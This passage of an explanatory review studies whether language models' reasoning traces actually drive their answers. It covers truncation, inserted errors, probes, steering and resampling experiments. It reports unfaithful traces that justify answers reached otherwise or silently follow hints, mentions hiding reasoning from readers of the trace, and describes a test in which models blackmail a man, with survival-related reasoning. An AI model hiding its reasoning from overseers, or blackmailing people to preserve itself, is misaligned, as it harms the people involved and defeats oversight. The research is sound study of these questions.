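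Astra appears to fit this description. OpenAI's tests indicate that it can't hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so it probably still has to reason visibly on tasks that require a trace, though fewer tasks now require one.

The argument weakens if the number of loops can vary. Raschka describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats four of its layers a chosen number of times, such as 8, 32 or 64. With 64 repeats, a pass through the model takes 260 layers, including two before the loop and two after it. If the operator can keep raising the number of loops for harder problems, the architecture no longer sets a fixed limit on how much serial computation the model can do before it has to write.

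The argument fails altogether for latent reasoning. A model that feeds its hidden states back can take as many serial steps as it could with a trace, without writing any of them as text. It might still write a trace because its training encourages it to, but it would not need to do so to get around a limit on depth.

The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back both the hidden state and the written token. Its trace looks ordinary, but the hidden state can also carry results from one pass to the next. The model might write "H, A, F, M" while the hidden state carries the same letters, so that changing the written ones has no effect. In an experiment that Raschka describes, this design shortened the traces of a model with one billion parameters without reducing its accuracy on mathematics problems. This reduction in length disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

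Latent reasoning also changes how training acts on the intermediate steps. In a standard model, sampling a token blocks the gradient, so training can't slightly adjust an earlier token's meaning to reduce a later error. Outcome reward can only make the whole token more or less likely. In COCONUT, the gradient passes through the hidden states, so training can adjust them by tiny amounts in any direction that improves the final answer. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to produce states that don't correspond to anything a person would understand, much more so than reinforcement learning on written tokens, which mostly searches among outputs that pretraining already made likely.

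## Cutting short or altering the trace to see whether the answer changes

Limits on serial computation can show that a model must write something down to solve a problem, but not whether a particular trace contributed to a particular answer. To test that, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes. Besides replacing the trace with filler, Lanham and colleagues introduced three such tests in 2023, and later studies build on them.

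### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In early answering, the experimenter keeps the question and the first part of the model's trace, deletes the rest, and makes the model answer immediately. The experimenter then measures how often this answer matches the one the model gave after its complete trace, whether or not either answer is correct.

To insert a mistake, the experimenter replaces one sentence of the trace with a wrong version, deletes everything after it and lets the model write the rest again. The measure is again how often the final answer matches the original. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

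Paraphrasing a trace tests whether it helps through its meaning or its exact wording. A second model, which can't see the question, rewords the beginning of the trace, and the first model continues from there. The experimenter leaves out the end because it usually states the answer, which the first model could copy. If the wording contained a hidden code, rewording would destroy it and accuracy would fall.

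In the arrow puzzle, early answering might cut the trace "H, A, F, M" after "H, A". An inserted mistake might change the trace to "H, A, J", and a paraphrase might begin "From C the path goes to H and then to A".

### The area above the curve

Suppose a model writes four-sentence traces for many questions, and an experimenter cuts each trace at every possible point. The results (invented for this example) might be:

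| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full trace | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

We can plot these shares against the fraction of the trace kept and join the points with straight lines. The four strips under the curve are each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.45, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The area under the curve is a quarter of the sum of these heights, or 0.675, so the area above it is 0.325. If the curve began at 96% and rose by one point per sentence, the area above it would be only 0.02. A larger area above the curve means the answer was settled later in the trace. Lanham and colleagues calculate an area for each trace length and average them, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

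They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful assistant and sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences.

| Task | Area, early answering | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without → with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
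| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The trace changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on less than 10% of the questions in each of the last three tasks. Paraphrasing the trace barely affected accuracy on nearly all tasks.

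The areas don't closely follow the gains in accuracy, since a trace can be load-bearing and still make the answer worse. On LogiQA, traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected. On HellaSwag, they spoiled more than they corrected.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues then controlled the difficulty with addition problems of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The answer was the same with and without a trace more often for larger models and easier sums. They suspect that a more capable model can often predict the answer without reasoning in writing. If so, whether reasoning is post-hoc depends on how hard the task is for the particular model.

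### Reasoning models that reach their answers early

Those models were not trained to reason at length, while current traces can run to thousands of tokens. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) made five open reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answer after each step of their traces on five sets of mathematics and science problems. Depending on the model, 41–52% of the tokens came after the earliest step at which the forced answer matched the final one.

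This count starts at the first match. If a model arrives at M, tries D and returns to M, everything after the first M counts as redundant, even though its answer was still changing for part of that time. Datta, Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) by counting from the last change of answer. They forced an answer before the first sentence and after every sentence. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, the answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

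These averages combine very different tasks. The table gives the share of questions on which the forced answer never changed, ignoring changes that the model reversed within a few sentences. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI, here set to high reasoning effort.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 67% | 73% | 64% |
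| Writing a search query | 63% | 80% | 97% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 24% | 38% | 15% |

In mathematics, then, the answer usually did change during the trace. When a model picks a tool, the trace almost never affects the choice.

The 760-token figure also seems to exclude traces in which the answer never changed. The answer never changed in 99% of Qwen3-4B's tool-choice traces, so nearly all of the tokens should count as coming after the decision, but the reported share is 57%. Including these traces would raise the overall share.

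Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut traces at fixed fractions instead. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from the outputs of a larger one, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They considered the problems that the model solved with its full trace and checked how many it still solved after a cut:

| Part of the trace kept | Correct answers that survived |
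|---|---|
| 75% | over 90% |
| 50% | about three-quarters |
| 25% | nearly half |

Some answers that were wrong with the full trace became right when it was cut, so later reasoning can also introduce errors. Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little to correctness. This conclusion fits the last quarter of the trace better than the rest, since cutting the second half lost about one in four correct answers.

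### What an early match leaves open

If a forced answer matches the final one, the model did not need the remaining tokens to give that answer to that question, but it may still have needed the earlier ones. Suppose a model writes "H, A, F, M. Let me check: C to H, H to A, A to F, F to M. Yes, M." More than half of this trace comes after the answer, but a model that can't follow four arrows in one pass could not have found M without the first few letters. Only a match when the answer is forced before the first sentence suggests that the model didn't need its trace at all, and with four options a guess will match about a quarter of the time.

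An early match also doesn't show that the model had already computed the answer before the cut. Suppose a model can follow two arrows in one pass. If we cut its trace after "H, A", it will answer M, because it can do the last two lookups while it answers. Without the cut, it might not have done them until it wrote F and M. Early answering therefore finds the point at which the model can do the remaining steps while answering, which may come before the point at which it computes the answer in the full trace.

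Forcing an answer puts the model in an unusual situation, since it rarely has to stop mid-calculation. Results for the same small DeepSeek model on the same 500 problems suggest how much this matters. With only a quarter of its trace left, the model kept fewer than half of its correct answers. But when Min and colleagues prompted it to skip its reasoning phase, it solved 79% of the problems, compared with 90% normally, while writing 80% fewer tokens, probably because it could still write a short solution in its answer. A poor result after a cut can therefore mean that the model had no room to finish, rather than that it needed all the removed text.

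Forced answers are also unstable. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's answer on mathematics problems changed about seven times per trace, but fewer than two of those changes lasted. They treat the brief changes as noise, though some could equally be hypotheses that the model tried and rejected, which would make them part of its reasoning.

The instructions a model receives after a trace is cut can affect the result as much as the cut does. In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted the opening steps of human-written solutions to school mathematics problems. A model asked to read off the answer from the remaining text was still nearly perfect, but its accuracy fell markedly when it had to solve the problem again from the same text. Reading off the answer mostly tests whether the answer still appears in the text, so it can make steps that were needed to derive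 the answer look unnecessary.

### Recovering from an altered trace

If a model relies on its trace, an inserted mistake should change the answer unless the model corrects it. For example, if an experimenter changes the trace to "H, A, J", the model may continue "Wait, A leads to F, not J" and still arrive at M. The usual measure then suggests that the model ignored its trace, even though it found the error by reading the trace.

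Current reasoning models do this often. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the traces of nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven alterations:

- a correct next step by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters scattered through a step
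- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of a step
- a wrong next step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about something else

The model then continued eight times from each altered trace, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were correct. Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases, and worst for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and for early alterations. But all the models had solved every problem in the test beforehand, so the results are weak evidence about problems near the limit of a model's ability.

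The text after an alteration shows that the models reacted to it, which a test of the final answer alone would miss. Normally about 15% of sentences in a trace express doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". This share rose sharply after an alteration, most of all after noise and errors, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph made traces at least 50% longer on average for every model, and more than seven times as long for the smallest.

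The doubt seems to contribute to recovery, not just accompany it. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after each alteration to the trace on logic problems, recovery improved in most cases. It improved by about 20 percentage points when the alteration was an unrelated opening placed 10% of the way through, but by only about one point when the alteration was a wrong step.

In another experiment, one model continued a trace that a different model had begun. After an alteration 30% of the way through, the smallest model recovered on 65% of problems when the trace was its own and on 67% when it came from QwQ-32B, the strongest of the three models compared. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when continuing the smallest model's traces. The ability of the model that finished the reasoning mattered far more than which model had written the first part. We would expect this if a capable model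 can redo the early steps when necessary. If so, the original steps may have been load-bearing but easy to replace.

Paraphrasing the trace lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including deliberate errors, even though it was meant to be harmless and a manual check of 100 examples found that it preserved the content. It reduced expressions of doubt to about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. Three models wrote traces about 60% shorter than before, but two others wrote traces more than three times as long.

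This does not necessarily contradict Lanham and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing has almost no effect. Their traces were a few sentences long and probably contained little self-correction for paraphrasing to remove. The tone of the earlier text can affect how carefully the model reasons afterwards, so a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing does not prove that the trace contained a hidden code.

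A changed answer, for its part, shows that the model used the altered text, but not that it needed the trace.

### Checking that rarely changes the answer

Much of the text after the answer first appears is verification, and on most questions it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model has the right answer to 85 of 100 questions halfway through its traces. In the second half, it corrects six wrong answers, changes one right answer to a wrong one, and keeps the other 93 answers the same. The second half therefore raises accuracy from 85% to 90% and cuts errors by a third, but early answering at the halfway point would show 93% agreement, which makes the second half look as if it has little effect.

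Min and colleagues measured how often stopping early prevents such corrections. One common rule stops the model once it gives a forced answer with more than 95% confidence. That answer was wrong 44% of the time, and the full trace corrected 42% of those errors. Another rule stops after three identical answers in a row, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer for several steps while it is still exploring the problem. The repeated answer was wrong 64% of the time, and the full trace corrected 55% of those errors. Stopping early therefore prevented a correct answer in roughly a fifth of the stops under the first rule and a third under the second.

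A more cautious rule waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself and the answer is both confident and stable. It cut token use by 26% on average without reducing accuracy. That is well below the 41–52% of tokens that came after the final answer first appeared, partly because it is impossible to be sure, while the model is still writing, that its current answer will be the final one.

### Contradictory answers to paired questions

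All these tests interfere with the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead look for contradictions between unaltered traces. They ask a model whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. One answer should be yes and the other no.

For example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the trace they show, the reason given is that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The reason given in that trace is that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together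 they suggest that something other than geography determined the answers.

The main test used 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is longer, leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
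- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
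| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

Models trained to reason at length did best, but some of their advantage may come from declining to answer. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear yes or no at least once in ten attempts on 27% of the questions. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer it had previously declined to give. Arcuschin and colleagues also estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguity could account for some of the few pairs these models failed.

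The contradictions don't prove that the answer came first, because the order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model gave inconsistent facts across the two traces, such as two release dates for the same film, without switching arguments. In about another 18%, it used the same facts in both traces but argued differently, which faulty recall can't explain.

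Even if a bias towards yes or no led the model to write a false date, its answer may still depend on that date, and might change if an experimenter corrected it. The paired test therefore gives evidence about whether a trace is faithful, while early answering and inserted mistakes help test whether it is load-bearing.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found mistakes that the models had made themselves. On problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, models sometimes reached the correct answer through a plainly invalid step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed after a "careful examination" that no solution exists for any n of 2 or more. The claim was correct, but nothing in the trace supported it. The model may have recalled the answer, guessed it, or done reasoning it didn't write down.

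### Harder tasks and longer chains

Traces matter most when a model can't answer well without them. In the clearest example, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add up 4, 8, 16 or 32 small numbers, writing the running total on a new line after each one. In the truncated version, the model saw only the first two or four lines of its own trace and had to give the final sum without writing any more lines.

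| Numbers to add | No trace | First 2 lines | First 4 lines | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 46% | – | 100% |
| 8 | 8% | 9% | 18% | 86% |
| 16 | 4% | 3% | 1% | 75% |
| 32 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 58% |

The truncated versions covered only problems the model had solved with its full trace, so it didn't fail because it couldn't do the arithmetic step by step. With 16 or 32 numbers, the first few lines of the trace didn't help without the rest. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

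Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of serial steps. But addition is not inherently serial, so the results show only that these two models had not learned a shortcut well enough to use it here. A larger model might add 16 numbers immediately, which would make its running totals post-hoc. If a computation has no shortcut, using a larger model would help much less unless the model also had more layers.

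Even on harder problems, models keep writing after they settle on an answer. Datta and colleagues repeated their test on three much harder sets of questions, including problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. The models changed their answers more often, but 32–67% of the tokens still came after the last change. A model is less likely to have the answer to a hard problem before it starts writing, but difficulty can also make checking the answer more worthwhile.

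## Reading the answer from activations and scoring single steps

Cutting a trace short shows what a model can answer from the remaining part, but it also interrupts the reasoning. Researchers can instead leave the trace intact and look for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute at each token.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. To build one for the arrow puzzle, we would run a model on thousands of puzzles and save the activations at the last token of each prompt, along with the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations. Training adjusts the weights until the highest score usually goes to the answer the model gave. If the probe also works on new puzzles, the activations carry information about the answer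 before the model has written anything.

However, the model may not use that information. One layer might work out M while the model still gets its final answer by reading the last letter of "H, A, F, M". The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If the activations held only the separate arrows, a powerful enough probe could learn to join them. A successful probe therefore shows that an answer can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model has settled on it.

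### Predicting the answer partway through

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. They studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux has 5,280 usable questions and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps of reasoning.

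- The probe read the activations at all tokens so far and learned which tokens to give more weight.
- For the forced answer, the model itself had to choose an option immediately.
- An outside reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text and named the option the model seemed to have chosen, or replied that it couldn't tell. Its instructions told it not to solve the question.

A linear probe that read one token at a time was 32% accurate for R1 on MMLU-Redux, barely above chance, while the probe that combined tokens reached 88%. Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. That check is weak, because no probe can learn to predict real answers from random labels. The forced answers are better evidence that the information was usable, because the model itself produced them.

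On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the outside reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. For an MMLU-Redux question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe gave another option an equally high probability until R1 noted that the question specified Python 3, and then the trace and the probe's prediction changed together.

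The researchers measured the gap as the difference in how fast the two accuracies rose. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace, and the reader's rises steadily from 20% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.75 per trace, so the gap measure is 0.60.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
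| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. A value near zero means the two accuracies rise at the same rate, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would also score zero. The reader also had instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess early, which lowers its accuracy at the start. Comparing easy and hard questions is therefore more informative than any single value.

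The probe could read the answer earlier in larger models. Averaged over the trace, its accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for R1. This fits Lanham and colleagues' suspicion that more capable models can more often predict the answer without writing out their reasoning. But the four smaller models are Qwen models that learned to reason from R1's outputs, so they differ from R1 in more than size.

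Boppana and colleagues also examined steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe started with at least 90% confidence and never fell below it. These traces had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, and the others had 4.5. The researchers conclude that backtracking reflects real uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that it occurs "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But the consistently confident traces still had about half the rate of the others, which is too high to support "almost exclusively". Hard questions could also cause both low confidence and backtracking, even if no particular "wait" marks a change of mind. R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a large shift on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended on how many steps the researchers counted as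 "after".

Because the probe takes little compute to run, it can also be used to decide when to stop the model. According to the abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how confident the probe must be. R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on both benchmarks while saving 68% of its tokens on MMLU-Redux at a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond at an 80% threshold.

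### A decision or just the next word

Just before a model writes "M", its activations must contain whatever makes M the likely next token. A probe for the final answer might pick this up even if the model has not decided on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes at the same positions, one for the next candidate the model would mention and one for its final answer. They used a synthetic puzzle with several candidates and chose moments just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. The probe for the next mention was right 97% of the time (23% for guessing), and the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time (19% for guessing).

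The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before that point to 39% at four tokens and 86% at one.

The order reversed in a setting closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, where Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions and the probe had access to the whole trace so far. There, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and probe together, so they can't identify the cause. One possible reason is that a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question but has to work out the answer to the synthetic puzzle.

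### Steering an answer before the trace begins

The next-word problem is less serious if the probe reads the answer before the trace starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. None had been trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning.

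The table shows the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question that the model answers "yes" than to a random one it answers "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how often, in samples of 50, the model changed a correct answer when the researchers replaced its trace with "..." or with a subtly wrong one.

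| Task | Accuracy without → with trace | AUC | Changed with "..." | Changed with wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% → 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logical deduction | 65% → 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Judging social behaviour | 90% → 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 78% → 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

On anachronisms, the model had its answer in advance and didn't need the trace, but it usually followed a wrong trace. On the sports questions, the probe predicted the answer well from the prompt, yet removing the trace changed half of the correct answers. A high AUC therefore doesn't mean the answer to each question is fixed in advance.

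Cox and colleagues tested whether the model responds to what the probe reads by steering it, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Their vector w was the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations h at one layer with h + αw, where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". This often reversed the answer. A large enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which would reverse about half of its answers, so they also tried random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. These had less effect, especially in the largest models.

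Some steered models produced false facts that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others produced correct facts and then the opposite conclusion. But in a sample of 200 reversed answers, another model classified 108 traces as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. The steering seems to have damaged the reasoning in many cases as well as redirecting it.

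Steering shows that changing the activations in this direction changes the answer, which a probe can't show. But it doesn't prove that the model normally relies on an answer it had before the trace. Cox and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes". They suggest stopping just before the answer to separate this effect from that of steering during the trace. Steering can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

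The same method mostly failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The AUC was lower on every task except anachronisms, and even there steering had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning made the answer depend more on the trace, but their steering method may work poorly on this model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did steer reasoning models' decisions about calling a software tool. A linear probe could sometimes read the decision before the first token of reasoning, and steering reversed 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. The trace then often justified the new decision. Datta and colleagues' forced answers also suggested that models make such choices before they write.

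### The true-thinking score

A probe of the final answer doesn't show which steps led to it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* scores each step by changing its numbers slightly, usually by 1 to 3, and forcing an answer immediately after it. (If a step has no numbers, the researchers delete it.) They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed too. The true-thinking score is

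TTS = ½ ( |p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)| ),

where p is the model's confidence in its original answer, C stands for the earlier steps, s is the step itself, and a prime marks an altered version. The first difference measures whether the answer needs the step when everything before it is correct. The second measures whether the step can support the answer when the earlier steps are wrong, as a correct check might.

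On MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, which the researchers count as decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring half removed. This cut the model's tokens per MATH problem by a third, from 732 to 488, and accuracy stayed at 88%.

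They also found a steering direction that affects whether a model uses a step, by subtracting the average activations at steps that scored zero from those at steps that scored at least 0.9. One test used cases where a 7-billion-parameter model had ignored an altered step and answered correctly. Adding the direction at that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector. The reverse test used cases where the altered step had misled the model. Subtracting the direction restored the correct answer in 56% of cases, but a random vector did so in 27%, so the evidence that steering can make a model ignore a step is weaker. These figures are for whichever layer worked best.

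### When two steps give the same result

Suppose a model has to work out 13 × 19 + 17 × 24. It can't multiply such numbers while answering, but it can add two products that it has written down. Its trace has three steps:

1. 13 × 19 = 247.
2. 17 × 24 = 408.
3. Check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408.

The answer is 655. Suppose the model's confidence in it is 98% whenever the trace contains both products, and 4% otherwise. Steps 2 and 3 both give 408, so confidence stays at 98% if we remove either one, but falls to 4% if we remove both. The model needs one of the two steps, but testing them one at a time would lead us to call both decorative.

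The true-thinking score goes wrong in a different way here. A forced answer after step 1 fails whether 247 is correct or not, because the other product is still missing, so step 1 scores zero. Step 2 scores ½ × (0.94 + 0) = 0.47. For step 3, changing the check makes no difference while step 2 is intact, and once the earlier numbers are altered, the check can't repair 247. It also scores zero. (If the question had asked only for 17 × 24, the second term would have given the check credit.)

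The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles redundancy better. To compute it, we add the steps in every possible order and average how much adding each one raises the confidence.

| Step | Drop when removed alone | True-thinking score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First product | 94 points | 0 | 63 points |
| 2. Second product | 0 | 0.47 | 16 points |
| 3. Check | 0 | 0 | 16 points |

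Step 1 completes the pair of products in four of the six orders, and steps 2 and 3 each complete it in one. The drawback is the amount of computation required. Because n steps have 2ⁿ possible subsets, a long trace allows only a rough estimate from random orders.

The paper's pruning results limit how common such errors can be. If most low-scoring steps were backups for one another, or early results like step 1, removing half of all steps at once should have hurt accuracy badly. Some low-scoring steps could still be backups for the steps that remained.

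### Edits that change how much the model relies on a step

Redundancy can also arise inside the network. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing and changed a digit in an intermediate result. At one step, the model's next result followed the altered digit only 21% of the time, which suggests that it barely used what it had written. When the researchers repeated the edit but forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited traces, it followed the altered digit 73% of the time. With attention patterns from other edited traces, the rate was 15%.

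The model apparently detects the error and shifts its attention away. If so, editing a step makes it look less important than it is in a correct trace. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and the task is simple enough that the model may not need to write out any steps. But the true-thinking score also relies on altered numbers, so it may count some steps as decorative because the model detected the change.

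### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided both edits and forced answers. They went back to the start of a sentence and let the model write the rest of the trace again 100 times. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. If S is the original sentence and T the one that replaces it,

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer after T, when T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer after S) ].

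D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions become more different. The researchers applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, but the leading 6 is only three bits long, 110. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that this sentence sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. Forced answering did not detect the effect, because at that point the model had not yet done any of the conversion and always answered wrongly.

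Across the 20 traces, forced answers changed most after calculations, while resampling gave higher importance scores to plans and backtracking. Once a trace includes a plan to convert a number, the model will probably do the calculation in any continuation, so resampling a sentence of that calculation changes little. A step can therefore score low because the model would produce it anyway, even if the answer depends on it. In the multiplication example, if step 2 were resampled, the model would probably still write 408 somewhere.

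In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by resampling until the content of a sentence no longer appeared anywhere later in the trace. In the multiplication example, resampling this way from step 2 would detect the joint effect of steps 2 and 3, but starting from step 3 would not, because step 2 would remain. The continuations in which the content never returns may also be unusual in other ways.

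They applied the method to a test in which models can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. Removing sentences about the model's own survival took about one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had much smaller effects than sentences with similar meanings that the model wrote itself. This is another reason to distrust a null result from an edit.

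Resampling can also reveal influences that a trace doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, and moved increasingly long portions of them into prompts that had no hint. The more text they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the traces were load-bearing even though they weren't faithful.

### Where probes and truncation agree

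Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used both methods on the same traces. They forced the model to answer after every sentence and located the largest jump in its confidence, which they call the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. They also trained a probe to recognise whether the model had no answer, a temporary one or its final one. The probe could often find the boundary approximately, but rarely the exact sentence. Stopping there saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

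The boundary came after 13–23% of the trace for Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect. The studies may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that the model could answer correctly without a trace, which probably removed many of the easy questions that produced the largest gaps in the other study.

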